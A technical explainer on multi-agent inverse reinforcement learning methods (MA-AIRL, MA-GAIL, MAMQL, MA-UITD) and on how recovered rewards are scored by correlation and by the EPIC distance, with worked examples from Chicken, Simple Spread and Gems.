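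If g can also depend on the action, it can absorb the whole advantage while h stays at zero, and the discriminator would work equally well. MA-AIRL's g takes the action as an input, so the proof does not cover it. The transitions are also random from one agent's point of view whenever the other agents randomise, even in a deterministic simulator. The h network makes it possible to separate out the shaping, but the training objective does not enforce this.

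The full training loop is:

1. Pretrain the policies by behaviour cloning.
2. Run all the policies together in the simulator and record their trajectories.
3. Draw one batch of steps from the demonstrations and one from the simulated trajectories.
4. For each agent, adjust g_i and h_i to increase log D_i on the expert batch and log(1 − D_i) on the simulated batch.
5. Score the simulated steps with either g_i or log D_i − log(1 − D_i), and update each policy to increase its score.
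6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until training converges, then output the policies and the g_i.

A policy trained on the second score in step 5 also learns from the shaping terms and the randomness bonus, so its success is not direct evidence that g_i is a good reward.

Returns from imitation also don't reliably show which method has recovered a reward. In cooperative communication, Yu and colleagues' experts averaged −12.71, MA-AIRL −12.73 and MA-GAIL −12.81, while random policies averaged −125.8. The gap is wider in cooperative navigation (experts −43.2, MA-AIRL −47.5, MA-GAIL −52.8), but MA-GAIL is still far closer to the experts than to random play (−391.3). Jeon and colleagues' method, MA-DAAC, keeps the adversarial scheme but changes how the policies learn so that it can handle more agents.

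### Where MA-AIRL departs from its theory

The theorems are about policies of the form π_i(a_i | a_−i, s), in which each agent responds to the others' current actions, but the algorithm uses policies of the form q_i(a_i | s), which depend only on the state. The algorithm's policies are more realistic when agents move simultaneously, because agents then can't see each other's current actions.

In the turn-taking equilibrium of Chicken, for example, each driver goes straight 42% of the time, but the two crash in only 0.005% of crossings. If they went straight at the same rate independently, they would crash in 18%. Policies that depend only on the state therefore cannot reproduce the behaviour that the theory attributes to the experts.

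Fitting the theoretical model to independent experts also gives the wrong reward. At λ = 1, drivers in the symmetric logit equilibrium go straight 22% of the time, whatever the other driver does. Maximizing the pseudolikelihood would therefore give a reward difference of −1.24 for either action by the other driver, while the true differences are +1 and −9. The experts in Yu and colleagues' experiments come from the same kind of training as the algorithm's own policies, so they also choose independently given the state.

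Yu and colleagues derive a function f_i of the joint action, but their pseudocode also narrows the algorithm by giving the discriminator and g_i only agent i's own action. The resulting reward cannot depend directly on what the other agents do in the same step. This limitation matters less in the particle tasks, where the state already contains every agent's position, than it would in a matrix game.

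### MAMQL: learning values and deriving the reward

Adversarial training is often unstable. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, avoid it for single agents by learning only one function, the soft value Q(s, a), which is the expected return including a bonus for future randomness. It determines both the policy and the reward:

$$V(s)=\log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a),\qquad \pi(a\mid s)=\exp\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big),\qquad r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]$$

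For example, if two actions have values 2 and 1, then V(s) is 2.31 and the agent takes the first action 73% of the time. If that action leads to a state with value 1, its reward at γ = 0.95 is 2 − 0.95 × 1 = 1.05.

Each Q corresponds to one reward, so the search for a reward becomes a search for a Q. One version of the objective is

$$\max_Q\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[r_Q(s,a)-\frac{1}{4\alpha}r_Q(s,a)^2\Big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_1)\big],$$

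where r_Q is the reward implied by Q, s₁ is the starting state and α sets the strength of the penalty. The first term favours high rewards for the experts' actions. The last term counteracts this by penalising a high value at the start, so raising every reward equally gains nothing. For finite sets of states and actions, the objective is concave in Q, and Garg and colleagues show that it has a unique maximum.

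The squared penalty makes that maximum unique and also determines how the reward is shaped. Adding any function c(s) to Q leaves the policy unchanged and adds c(s) − γE[c(s′)] to the reward, which is potential shaping. On the experts' data, the changes in the first and last terms cancel. The method therefore picks the equivalent shaped reward with the smallest squared values on the demonstrations. The experts' behaviour provides no evidence for that choice. Garg and colleagues note that their recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, which makes them hard to reuse elsewhere.

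Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, bring this approach to games. Their method, MAMQL, averages each agent's values over the other agents' policies:

$$\bar Q_i(s,a_i)=\mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}\sim\pi_{-i}}\big[Q_i(s,a_i,a_{-i})\big],\qquad \pi_i(a_i\mid s)\propto \exp \bar Q_i(s,a_i)$$

This turns the game into one single-agent problem per agent. IESAR, the method of Fu and colleagues, uses the same reduction. MAMQL assumes that experts respond noisily to what the others do on average, so the policies in its theory depend only on the state. It would correctly interpret the independent drivers, whose difference of −1.24 is the average of +1 and −9, weighted by how often the other driver swerves or goes straight.

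The averaged values imply a reward for each transition, as in the single-agent formula, and MAMQL then fits a separate reward network to these rewards by least squares. This second fitting step makes the reward explicit, but it adds its own error to any error in the values. If the network takes the full joint action as input, its architecture and training determine any part of the reward that the averaged values do not.

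Sampling also biases the objective. The objective squares a quantity that contains the expected value of the next state, but a recorded transition shows only one next state. Using that single sample adds, on average, γ² times the variance of V(s′) to the correct square. Suppose the next state is worth 0 or 10 with equal probability, depending on what another agent does. At γ = 0.95, the extra term is about 22.6, even if the implied reward is exactly right. Training can reduce this term by making V flatter than it should be. The variance usually grows with the number of agents acting at random.

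MAMQL needs a simulator because it trains partly on trajectories from its own current policies. It also needs discrete actions because computing V involves summing over them. Garg and colleagues handle continuous actions by training an additional policy network, but MAMQL does not include this extension.

### MA-UITD: learning from fixed recordings

Neither a simulator nor a short list of actions is available to someone who studies, for example, the movements of animals. *MA-UITD* describes a method for such data. Its name stands for multi-agent unilateral inverse temporal difference learning, and it represents each agent's reward as

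$$r_i(s') = \Phi(s')^\top w_i.$$

The network Φ maps the state the agents reach to a list of numbers, called features, which all the agents share. The preference vector w_i contains agent i's weight for each feature. Two agents with opposite interests can have weights of opposite sign for the same features.

To connect this reward to behaviour, the method learns successor features, the expected discounted sum of future features after an action. It averages these over the agent's belief about what the others will do, which gives Ψ̄_i(s, a_i). The action's value is Ψ̄_i(s, a_i)ᵀw_i, and the method assumes that the agent chooses actions by the logit formula.

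The game of Chicken illustrates the separation of beliefs from preferences. Three features record whether a driver got through while the other swerved, gave way to a driver who went straight, or crashed, and the driver gives them weights of 1, −1 and −10. If the driver believes that the other goes straight 10% of the time, the expected features are (0.9, 0, 0.1) for going straight and (0, 0.1, 0) for swerving, so both are worth −0.1. If the belief changes to 50%, going straight is worth −4.5 and swerving −0.5. The weights, which represent the driver's preferences, are the same in both cases.

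In theory, an agent's belief about the others can describe a logit equilibrium, in which everyone predicts the others correctly, or agents who assume that the others reason one step less than they do. The offline version, however, sets each agent's belief to the recorded behaviour, so if the agent was mistaken about its partners, the error distorts the inferred reward. Suppose a driver believes that others go straight half the time, when they do so only 10% of the time, and the driver's choices imply that the expected payoff of going straight is 4 lower than that of swerving. An analyst who knows the other payoffs but assumes the driver's beliefs are correct would infer a crash payoff of −50 instead of the true −10. *MA-UITD* leaves joint inference of beliefs and rewards to future work.

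### Two losses and no simulator

Training alternates between two losses. The contrastive loss compares the recorded action a⁺ with K alternatives a⁻ₖ:

$$L_i^{\text{con}}=-\log\frac{\exp(q^+/\tau)}{\exp(q^+/\tau)+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(q_k^-/\tau)},\qquad q=\bar\Psi_i(s,a_i)^\top w_i$$

Here q⁺ and q⁻ₖ are the values of the recorded action and the alternatives, and τ sets the assumed noise in the agent's choices. The loss falls as the recorded action's value rises relative to those of the alternatives. It avoids the integral over all possible actions that the logit formula requires when actions are continuous. With discrete actions, the method uses the ordinary likelihood.

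A weakness of the continuous version is that it draws alternatives from the agent's actions at other moments in the data, so common actions often appear as alternatives. The ideal score is therefore the logarithm of the ratio between an action's frequency in the current state and its frequency overall. If one action accounts for 40% of choices in this state and 20% overall, and another for 10% and 5%, they get the same score, although the logit model would put them 1.39 apart at τ = 1. The published loss doesn't correct for this.

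The temporal-difference loss makes the successor features consistent from one step to the next:

$$L_i^{\text{TD}}=\Big\|\bar\Psi_i(s_t,a_{i,t})-\big[\Phi(s_{t+1})+\gamma\bar\Psi_i(s_{t+1},a_{i,t+1})\big]\Big\|^2$$

The features expected after an action should equal the features of the next state plus the discounted features expected from that state onward. Two consecutive recorded steps supply everything in this formula. The other agents' recorded actions affect the next state, so averaging over many steps also averages over their behaviour. Training computes the discounted term with a slowly updated copy of the network and treats it as fixed.

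Both losses are necessary. Setting every feature to zero would satisfy the temporal-difference loss perfectly, but it would make all actions equally good and so do badly on the contrastive loss. The contrastive loss doesn't change if the same amount c(s) is added to the value of every action in state s. This would normally correspond to adding c(s) − γc(s′) to the reward, but a reward that depends only on the arrival state s′ usually can't represent that term. Restricting the reward to this form therefore removes much of the shaping ambiguity, provided that the true reward also has this form.

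The values also leave out the randomness bonus that MA-AIRL and MAMQL include. With five actions, uniformly random play earns a bonus of about 1.6 per step, so the methods can infer different rewards from the same multi-step behaviour even with perfect data.

### A compatible reward

*MA-UITD* seeks a reward compatible with the recorded behaviour, not the unique true one. It counts a reward as compatible if, given the agent's belief, the reward makes the recorded actions more likely than the alternatives. This test provides little information about the reward in states that the agents never visited, where *MA-UITD* warns that the estimates depend mostly on the regularisation and the choice of network.

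The choice of inputs adds further assumptions. In the simulated version of Simple Spread, the reward network receives only the distances between agents and landmarks and between agents, which are the quantities that determine the true reward. The comparison is fair because the competing methods received the same information, but an analyst with real data has to guess which quantities matter.

The resulting policies reproduce the experts' behaviour well in some tasks and poorly in others. In Simple Spread with discrete actions, their average return was −21.8, close to the experts' −21.6. In Simple Push with continuous actions, the learned adversary's average return was −2.29, compared with the experts' −0.06. These policies choose actions directly from the learned values, so their returns are better evidence about the values than about the reward function. All the simulated tasks had two agents,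 and *MA-UITD* leaves larger groups to future work.

Another task, Gems, tests learning from demonstrations that mix two ways of playing. Each agent can collect a gem of its own for a reward of 1, or the two can collect a purple gem together for 6. Half the demonstrations were fully cooperative and half fully competitive. Purple gems made up 45% of the gems collected by MA-UITD's policies, 51% of those collected by MAMQL's and none of those collected by MA-AIRL's. The mixture violates MA-AIRL's assumption that the experts follow a single equilibrium. But the other two methods also fit one policy per agent, so the violated assumption may not fully explain MA-AIRL's result.

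Of the four methods, only MA-UITD can learn from recordings alone. If a simulator is available, MAMQL avoids adversarial training when the actions are discrete, and MA-AIRL also handles continuous actions. MA-GAIL is suitable for copying behaviour when the reward isn't needed.

| Method | Assumption about the experts | Data needed | Actions | Reward output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MA-GAIL | Nash equilibrium with unique best responses | Demonstrations and a simulator | Discrete or continuous | Discriminator, which becomes constant as imitation succeeds |
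| MA-AIRL | Unique turn-taking logit equilibrium | Demonstrations and a simulator | Discrete or continuous | g_i, with shaping only partly removed |
| MAMQL | Noisy responses to the others' average behaviour | Demonstrations and a simulator | Discrete | Separate network fitted to the rewards implied by the values |
| MA-UITD | Noisy responses to correct beliefs about the others; reward depends on the arrival state | Demonstrations only | Discrete or bounded continuous | Φ(s′)ᵀw_i, a reward compatible with the behaviour |

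## Correlating the recovered reward with the true one

When the experimenter knows the true reward, the simplest test is to evaluate both rewards at the same points and see how well they agree. Yu and colleagues summarise the agreement with two coefficients, Pearson's and Spearman's, and *MA-UITD* uses the same two. Write x_k for the true reward at the k-th point, y_k for the recovered reward there, and x̄ and ȳ for the averages. The Pearson correlation (PCC) is

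$$\text{PCC}=\frac{\sum_k (x_k-\bar x)(y_k-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_k (x_k-\bar x)^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_k (y_k-\bar y)^2}}$$

The PCC is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and 0 if there is no linear trend. Its square is the share of the variance in one reward that a straight-line fit to the other explains. The fit explains 81% of the variance when the PCC is 0.9, but only 36% when it is 0.6.

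The Spearman correlation (SCC) is the same formula applied to the values' ranks, with tied values given their average rank. The SCC is 1 whenever the two rewards put all the points in the same order, even if the relationship between them is curved.

The two coefficients penalise different mistakes. The Chicken reward that swaps the values for facing a driver who yields has a PCC of 0.99 but an SCC of 0.8, because the SCC treats a crash as the lowest of four outcomes, regardless of how large its penalty is. Changing the crash payoff from −10 to −2 instead lowers the PCC to 0.87 but leaves the SCC at 1, even though a driver with that reward would go straight against opponents who are much more likely to go straight themselves.

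Multiplying the recovered reward by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, changes neither coefficient. The multiplication is harmless, but the constant can matter when agents influence how long an episode lasts. In Gems, the two-agent collecting game, an episode ends when a gem is collected or after 80 steps. If the recovered reward equals the true one plus 1 at every step, both correlations are 1. Yet an agent trained on this reward could earn 80, before discounting, by avoiding every gem, and only 26 by sharing the purple gem at step 20.

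### Which output, and on whose data

Adversarial methods produce several functions that could be treated as the recovered reward. In MA-AIRL, one of these is f, which ends up close to the logarithm of the expert's action probability. If an expert takes its preferred action 95% of the time in every state, f is about −0.05 at nearly every recorded step, whether the agent is far from its landmark or already there. The true reward varies with that distance, so f would correlate poorly with it even after perfect training. Yu and colleagues instead compare the true reward with g, the part of f without the shaping term. For MA-GAIL they use log D, where D is the discriminator's output.

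The choice of data can matter as much as the choice of function. The Chicken reward with the swapped values has a PCC of 0.99 if each of the four outcomes counts once. The PCC is 0.87 if the outcomes are weighted by how often they occur when two drivers independently go straight 10% of the time, as in the game's mixed equilibrium. Crashes make up only 1% of those crossings, but without them the PCC drops to 0.35, and a sample of 50 crossings has about a 60% chance of containing none. If the drivers obey a traffic light instead, only two outcomes occur, and the PCC is exactly 1 because any two points lie on a straight line. The recovered reward is the same in all four cases and would produce the same bad driving.

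Expert recordings are a narrow sample in the same way. Skilled agents rarely collide or wander off, so their data barely test the recovered rewards for these behaviours. Narrow data can also give a good reward a low PCC. Suppose a recovered reward equals the true one plus random error with a standard deviation of 1. The PCC is 0.71 on data where the true reward also has a standard deviation of 1, and 0.97 on more varied data where the true reward has a standard deviation of 4. Scoring on held-out episodes guards against memorisation, but episodes from the same experts are just as narrow.

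### Single steps or whole episodes

An evaluator can correlate the rewards of individual transitions, or add up the rewards in each episode and correlate the returns. The difference is easy to see with three episodes of two steps each:

| Episode | True rewards | Recovered rewards | Return under either reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1, −3 | −3, −1 | −4 |
| 2 | −4, −6 | −6, −4 | −10 |
| 3 | −7, −9 | −9, −7 | −16 |

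The returns are identical, so they correlate at 1.0. Across the six transitions, the rewards have a PCC of 0.71 and an SCC of 0.83. But within every episode, the recovered reward rises by 2 where the true reward falls by 2.

The numerator of the PCC is the sum of two parts, one from differences between episode averages and one from differences within episodes. Here the first part is 36 and the second is −6, while the denominator is 42, so the PCC is (36 − 6)/42 = 0.71. If the episode averages were 30 apart instead of 3, the PCC would be 0.997, even though the rewards within every episode would still be in reverse order. Subtracting each episode's average from its rewards before correlating removes the first part, and the correlation in this example becomes −1.

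Episodes in the particle tasks do differ in this way, because agents and landmarks start in different places and some layouts are harder than others. A recovered reward that measures only the difficulty of the layout stays constant within each episode, at −2, −5 and −8. It correlates with the true returns at 1.0 and with the true transition rewards at 0.93. But agents cannot move the landmarks, so a reward that depends only on the landmarks' positions gives them no reason to choose one action over another.

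Adding up rewards also averages out noise. Suppose half of the true reward's variance lies between episodes and the other half varies independently from step to step, and the recovered reward adds independent noise to each step with three times the variance of the true reward. The PCC is then 0.5 per transition and 0.95 for the returns of 50-step episodes.

Per-transition correlation has a weakness of its own: potential shaping can lower it sharply without affecting optimal behaviour.

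### The 2019 scores

Yu and colleagues ran the first of these tests on MA-AIRL and compared it with MA-GAIL. Both methods learned from 200 expert episodes of 50 steps each.

| Task | MA-GAIL: PCC | MA-GAIL: SCC | MA-AIRL: PCC | MA-AIRL: SCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation | 0.556 | 0.792 | 0.882 | 0.934 |
| Cooperative communication | 0.612 | 0.879 | 0.848 | 0.936 |
| Keep-away, agent heading for the target | 0.497 | 0.424 | 0.720 | 0.534 |
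| Keep-away, adversary | 0.392 | 0.653 | 0.667 | 0.907 |
| Keep-away, average | 0.445 | 0.538 | 0.694 | 0.721 |

MA-AIRL scores higher in every row, but the size of its lead is harder to interpret because MA-GAIL's score depends on when training stops. Yu and colleagues tracked the PCC during training in cooperative navigation. MA-GAIL's PCC was high at first and then fell dramatically, as the theory predicts, while MA-AIRL's stayed high throughout. Stopping MA-GAIL early would have narrowed the gap, but choosing the best moment requires the true reward, which isn't available in real applications.

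The averages for keep-away hide a large difference between the two agents. With MA-AIRL, the rank correlation is 0.907 for the adversary but only 0.534 for the agent heading for the target, although the PCC is slightly higher for the latter. For the cooperative tasks, the paper gives only averages over the agents and the spread across them, which for the PCC is 0.028 in navigation and 0.099 in communication. This spread doesn't measure how much the scores would change if someone repeated the training.

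Yu and colleagues also found that the rewards recovered for different agents in the cooperative tasks correlated highly with one another, which they take as a sign that MA-AIRL discovered the common goal without being told it. But part of this agreement follows from the scores in the table. The agents share one true reward, and two functions that each correlate with it at 0.882 must correlate with each other at 0.56 or more on the same data.

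A more serious difficulty is that Yu and colleagues describe the calculation in two ways. They first say that they correlate true and inferred rewards for the same state-action pairs, then that they compare each trajectory's true return with the signal from the discriminator. The paper is unclear about which procedure produced the scores and whose trajectories were used. If 0.882 is a correlation between returns, the agreement at individual steps could be far weaker. Yu and colleagues have released their code, so anyone comparing new results with these can rerun the evaluation both ways.

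### A failed reproduction

Jeon and colleagues measured the same correlation with their own implementation of MA-AIRL and could not reproduce the 2019 results. They suggest that differences between the implementations may be responsible. Their episodes were half as long, their policies started from random weights instead of behaviour cloning, and their experts learned with a different algorithm and took only their most probable actions when recording demonstrations.

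Jeon and colleagues also changed the regularisation, the term that keeps the discriminator from fitting its data too closely. Yu and colleagues penalise large weights in the reward network. Jeon and colleagues instead add a bonus for uncertain discriminator outputs, because this gave much better imitation and better results when new agents trained on the recovered reward. Penalising large weights favours smooth functions, and the true rewards in these tasks are mostly smooth functions of distance. Dropping the penalty might therefore lower the correlation while improving the agents. This is only a guess, since Jeon and colleagues report no experiment that isolates each change's effect on the correlation.

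Jeon and colleagues' second finding is more important than the failed reproduction. They trained new agents on a recovered reward and, during training, tracked that reward's correlation with the true reward and how close the agents came to the experts' true returns. The agents reached expert behaviour even though the correlation was low.

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, subtracting 3 from the player's reward whenever the partner cooperates doesn't change the player's choices, but the PCC with the original reward is only 0.32. Subtracting 10 doesn't change them either, and the PCC is −0.89. An evaluator who relied on the PCC would reject this second reward and accept the Chicken reward, which has a PCC of 0.99 but leads to the wrong choices.

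### The 2026 retest

In October 2026, *MA-UITD* compared its own method with MA-AIRL and MAMQL in a test that avoids several of the ambiguities of the 2019 one. The scores are correlations between the recovered and true immediate rewards at individual transitions, from 500 episodes not used in training. Each method was trained three times with different random seeds.

The tasks are Simple Spread, Simple Push and Gems, each with two agents and, in this comparison, discrete actions. Simple Spread has two landmarks instead of the three in Yu and colleagues' cooperative navigation. Each task has between 500 and 4,000 episodes of demonstrations. For Simple Spread and Simple Push, the experts were trained with the code that Yu and colleagues used in 2019.

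Each cell gives the PCC followed by the SCC, averaged over the three training runs:

| Task and role | MA-AIRL | MAMQL | MA-UITD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread | 0.641, 0.745 | −0.140, −0.154 | 0.940, 0.942 |
| Simple Push, adversary | 0.178, 0.145 | 0.081, 0.000 | 0.564, 0.372 |
| Simple Push, good agent | 0.581, 0.375 | −0.003, −0.074 | 0.854, 0.554 |
| Gems | 0.230, 0.145 | 0.142, 0.174 | 0.711, 0.321 |

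MA-AIRL's scores are lower in the retest than in 2019, when its PCC was 0.882 in navigation and 0.667 for the keep-away adversary. The retest used different tasks, data and inputs, so it isn't a replication. But it also used fewer agents and more demonstrations, which should have made recovery easier. The scores may differ because the 2019 ones were correlations between returns, or because the adversary's true reward isn't the same in the two versions of the task.

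Most of MA-UITD's leads are large compared with the variation between training runs. The exception is for the adversary in Simple Push, where MA-UITD's PCC has a standard deviation of 0.184 across the three runs. A 95% confidence interval for its average PCC would extend from about 0.1 to the maximum of 1, a range that includes MA-AIRL's 0.178.

### Why 0.94 overstates what the method can do

In Simple Spread, the true reward is easy for the reward network to learn because it is a simple function of the five distances the network receives as input. It is the negative of the summed distances from each of the two landmarks to the nearer agent, minus a penalty if the agents collide.

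All three methods had this help, so it doesn't explain MA-UITD's lead. It does make 0.94 a poor guide to problems where nobody knows what the reward depends on. MA-UITD scored lower in Simple Push, where the reward network received positions and had to compute distances from them. The tasks differ in other ways too, so the inputs may not fully explain the lower scores.

MA-UITD's restriction to arrival-state rewards also suits these tasks, where the true rewards depend on where the agents end up. MA-AIRL's g and MAMQL's reward network have more freedom to represent shaped versions of the reward, which could lead to equally good behavior but correlate poorly with the true reward. *MA-UITD* also reports an extensive search for good training settings for all three methods, but doesn't report which score guided it. If the search used the correlation with the true reward, it relied on information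 that would be unavailable in a real application.

A plainly inadequate reward can also have a high PCC. Suppose that in Simple Spread each expert heads for a different landmark, and the reward recovered for the first agent is minus its distance from its own landmark, ignoring the second agent. If the two agents' distances vary independently with equal variance, and collisions are rare, this reward's PCC with the shared true reward is 0.71, higher than MA-AIRL's 0.641. If the distances have a correlation of 0.5 because both agents approach their landmarks as the episode goes on, the PCC is 0.87. Yet two agents trained on a reward for being near any landmark could both go to the same one.

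Maps of the recovered rewards in *MA-UITD* suggest that something similar happened. Each map shows the reward as one agent moves across the plane while the other agent and the landmarks stay fixed. Under the true reward, once one agent is close to a landmark, the other landmark becomes relatively more attractive to its partner. MA-UITD's reward has this pattern and is nearly identical for the two agents. MA-AIRL's has narrow peaks around individual landmarks. MAMQL's is high in places where the true reward is not, and it differs markedly between the agents, although they share a goal. The maps show directly whether a reward depends on the partner's position, which a PCC of 0.641 does not.

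### Sparse rewards and the limits of ranking

In Gems, MA-UITD's PCC is 0.711 but its SCC only 0.321. The low SCC looks like a failure to order the rewards correctly, but most of the shortfall comes from ties. The 500 test episodes contain 10,274 transitions. An agent is rewarded only for collecting a gem, which ends the episode, so at least 95% of its true rewards are zero and share one rank. A neural network gives all those steps slightly different values, and the SCC counts the differences as errors. If a share p of the true rewards is tied at zero and the recovered values all differ, the SCC cannot exceed about

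$$\sqrt{1-p^3}$$

With p = 0.951, this is 0.37. Even a recovered reward that ranked the rewarded steps in the correct order, above all other steps, could score no higher, so 0.321 is close to the maximum. MA-AIRL's 0.145 is less than half the maximum.

The PCC has a different problem in this task, because the largest reward dominates it. If half the test episodes end with the purple gem, a recovered reward that gives 6 for that gem and nothing for an agent's own gem has a PCC of 0.99 with the true reward. Yet an agent trained on it would have no reason to collect its own gem when the other agent doesn't cooperate.

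### Good imitation with an uncorrelated reward

*MA-UITD* also measured the true returns of the policies that each method learned alongside its reward. Higher is better in every row:

| Task and role | Expert | MA-AIRL | MAMQL | MA-UITD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread | −21.592 | −22.135 | −28.098 | −21.848 |
| Simple Push, adversary | 0.722 | −0.041 | 0.468 | 0.586 |
| Simple Push, good agent | −7.228 | −7.885 | −7.443 | −7.319 |
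| Gems, average of both agents | 3.581 | 0.516 | 2.587 | 2.953 |

As the good agent in Simple Push, MAMQL came within 0.215 of the expert's return, while MA-AIRL fell short by 0.657. But MAMQL's recovered reward had a PCC of −0.003 with the true reward, compared with 0.581 for MA-AIRL's. MAMQL also had a higher return but a lower PCC as the adversary and in Gems. MA-AIRL did better on both measures only in Simple Spread.

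This is possible because MAMQL's policies don't depend on its separate reward network, so errors in fitting that network don't affect them. A PCC near zero could mean either that the fitting went wrong or that the network learned a heavily shaped reward that leads to the same behaviour. Training new agents on the reward network alone would help distinguish the two explanations.

The 2019 results include a milder case, from keep-away. Against an expert adversary, the agent heading for the target had an average return of −6.785 when trained with MA-AIRL and −6.978 with MA-GAIL, with a reported spread of about 0.31 for each. Those returns are hard to tell apart, but the PCCs for the same role were 0.720 and 0.497. Returns from imitation therefore can't replace a test of the reward, even when the same method leads on both.

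### What to ask of a reported correlation

A correlation is hard to interpret unless the paper also provides the following:

- **The exact function and when training stopped.** The rule for stopping, and for choosing the training settings, shouldn't use the true reward.
- **The source of the data.** Separate scores for expert, learner and random behaviour would show whether the agreement extends beyond what experts normally do.
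- **The unit of comparison.** Scores for individual transitions are more informative than scores for returns, and should come with a version that subtracts each episode's average first.
- **A score for each agent, with the variation across training runs.** An average over agents can hide one whose reward the method failed to recover.
- **The inputs to the reward network, and a simple baseline.** In a cooperative task, a natural baseline is a reward that ignores the other agents. For sparse rewards, the paper should also give the highest SCC that ties allow.

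If a simulator is available, the evaluator can add a more direct check by fixing the state and the other agents' actions, varying one agent's action, and testing whether the same action gets the highest true and recovered rewards. The Chicken reward with a PCC of 0.99 fails this check when the other driver yields, while the prisoner's dilemma reward with a PCC of −0.89 passes whether the partner cooperates or defects. In longer games, the check has to compare expected returns instead of immediate rewards, because an action that lowers the immediate reward may lead to higher rewards later.

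## Removing shaping before the comparison: the EPIC distance

A recovered reward may correlate poorly with the true reward because it is wrong or only because it is heavily shaped. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance, which separates these two cases for single agents. EPIC converts each reward to a canonical form, which is the same for every shaped version of that reward, and then correlates the canonical forms.

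### The canonical form

For a step from state s to state s′ with action a, the canonical form of a reward R is

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The evaluator chooses a distribution over states and another over actions. S and S′ are independent draws from the first, and A is a draw from the second. The four terms work as follows:

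- R(s, a, s′) is the reward itself. Shaping with a potential φ adds γφ(s′) − φ(s) to it.
- −E[R(s, A, S′)] subtracts the average reward for leaving s. Shaping lowers that average by φ(s), so subtracting it cancels the −φ(s) in the first term.
- γE[R(s′, A, S′)] adds the discounted average reward for leaving s′. Shaping lowers this by γφ(s′), which cancels the other half.
- −γE[R(S, A, S′)] is the same for every step. It cancels the constants that the previous two terms leave behind.

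The second step turns the correlation ρ between the two canonical forms into the Pearson distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 when ρ is 1, about 0.71 when ρ is 0, and 1 when ρ is −1. The square root makes small disagreements look larger, so a correlation of 0.99 gives a distance of 0.07, and 0.9 gives 0.22. The evaluator computes ρ over transitions from a coverage distribution, which is chosen separately from the distributions used in the canonical form.

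A world with two states, x and y, is small enough to check by hand. Suppose γ is 0.5, all sampling is uniform, and the reward is 1 for moving from x to y and 0 otherwise. We then shape this reward with φ(x) = 4 and φ(y) = 0.

| Step | Reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x to x | 0 | −2 | −2 | −0.375 |
| x to y | 1 | −4 | −3 | 0.375 |
| y to x | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.125 |
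| y to y | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.125 |

The raw rewards have a PCC of −0.68, which alone would suggest that the second reward is nearly the opposite of the first. The original reward averages 0.5 for steps leaving x, 0 for steps leaving y and 0.25 overall, so its canonical form assigns the step from x to y a reward of 1 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375. For the shaped reward, these averages are −2.5, 1 and −0.75, so its canonical form assigns the same step −3 + 0.5 × 1 + 2.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. The two canonical forms also match on the other three steps, so the EPIC distance is 0.

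EPIC removes the shaping only if the evaluator uses the same γ as the shaping. In this example, using γ = 0.9 in the canonical form raises the distance between the two rewards from 0 to 0.56. A paper that reports EPIC distances therefore also has to report the discount factor.

EPIC also ignores constants, as ordinary correlation does, even in games like Gems where they matter.

### Estimating it from samples

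With continuous states, nobody can compute the averages exactly. Gleave and colleagues draw one batch of N_V transitions from the coverage distribution and a second batch B_M of N_M state-action pairs (z, u). They then approximate the canonical form of each transition in the first batch by

$$R(s,a,s') + \frac{\gamma}{N_M}\sum_{(z,u)\in B_M} R(s',u,z) - \frac{1}{N_M}\sum_{(z,u)\in B_M} R(s,u,z)$$

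The constant term drops out because it doesn't affect the correlation. Computing the distance with 32,768 samples per batch, as in most of the EPIC paper's experiments, takes about a billion evaluations of the reward function but no training. With 4,096 samples per batch, 25 comparisons on a simple task took 17 seconds, and the 95% confidence intervals were at most 0.023 wide. Training policies on the rewards instead would have taken about four hours. However, *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that the formula pairs states at random, so it needs rewards for transitions that may be physically impossible, where learned rewards are unreliable.

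*Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that if a reward depends only on the arrival state s′, its canonical form differs from it only by a constant, so EPIC is the Pearson distance between the raw rewards. Both the true reward in Simple Spread and the reward that MA-UITD recovers have this form, so MA-UITD's PCC of 0.940 corresponds to an EPIC distance of about 0.17 on the same transitions. The rewards that MA-AIRL and MAMQL recover can contain shaping, so EPIC could be used to separate the effect of shaping on their poor scores from the effect of real errors.

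### What a small distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much an agent can lose by optimising the recovered reward R̂ instead of the true reward R. Writing G_R(π) for the expected return of policy π under R,

$$G_R(\pi^*_R) - G_R(\pi^*_{\hat R}) \le \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R,\hat R)$$

where π*_R and π*_R̂ are optimal policies for the two rewards, and ‖R‖₂ is the root mean square of the true reward. K measures how well the coverage distribution represents what the two policies do. At every time step, neither policy may make a transition with more than K times its probability under the coverage distribution. If coverage leaves out a transition that one of the policies makes, no finite K exists and the theorem guarantees nothing.

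The bound is loose. In the two-state world, K is 4 and ‖R‖₂ is 0.5, so the right-hand side is 64 times the distance, while the best possible return starting from x is only 1.33. The bound is useful only if the distance is below about 0.02, which means a correlation above 0.999.

A large EPIC distance need not mean a large loss, so the converse of the theorem is false. If the next state is random regardless of the agent's action, and rewards depend only on the state, then all policies earn the same return under any given reward function, even if the reward functions being compared differ greatly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (2021) describes this as a limitation of EPIC, since EPIC can separate rewards that lead to similar optimal policies.

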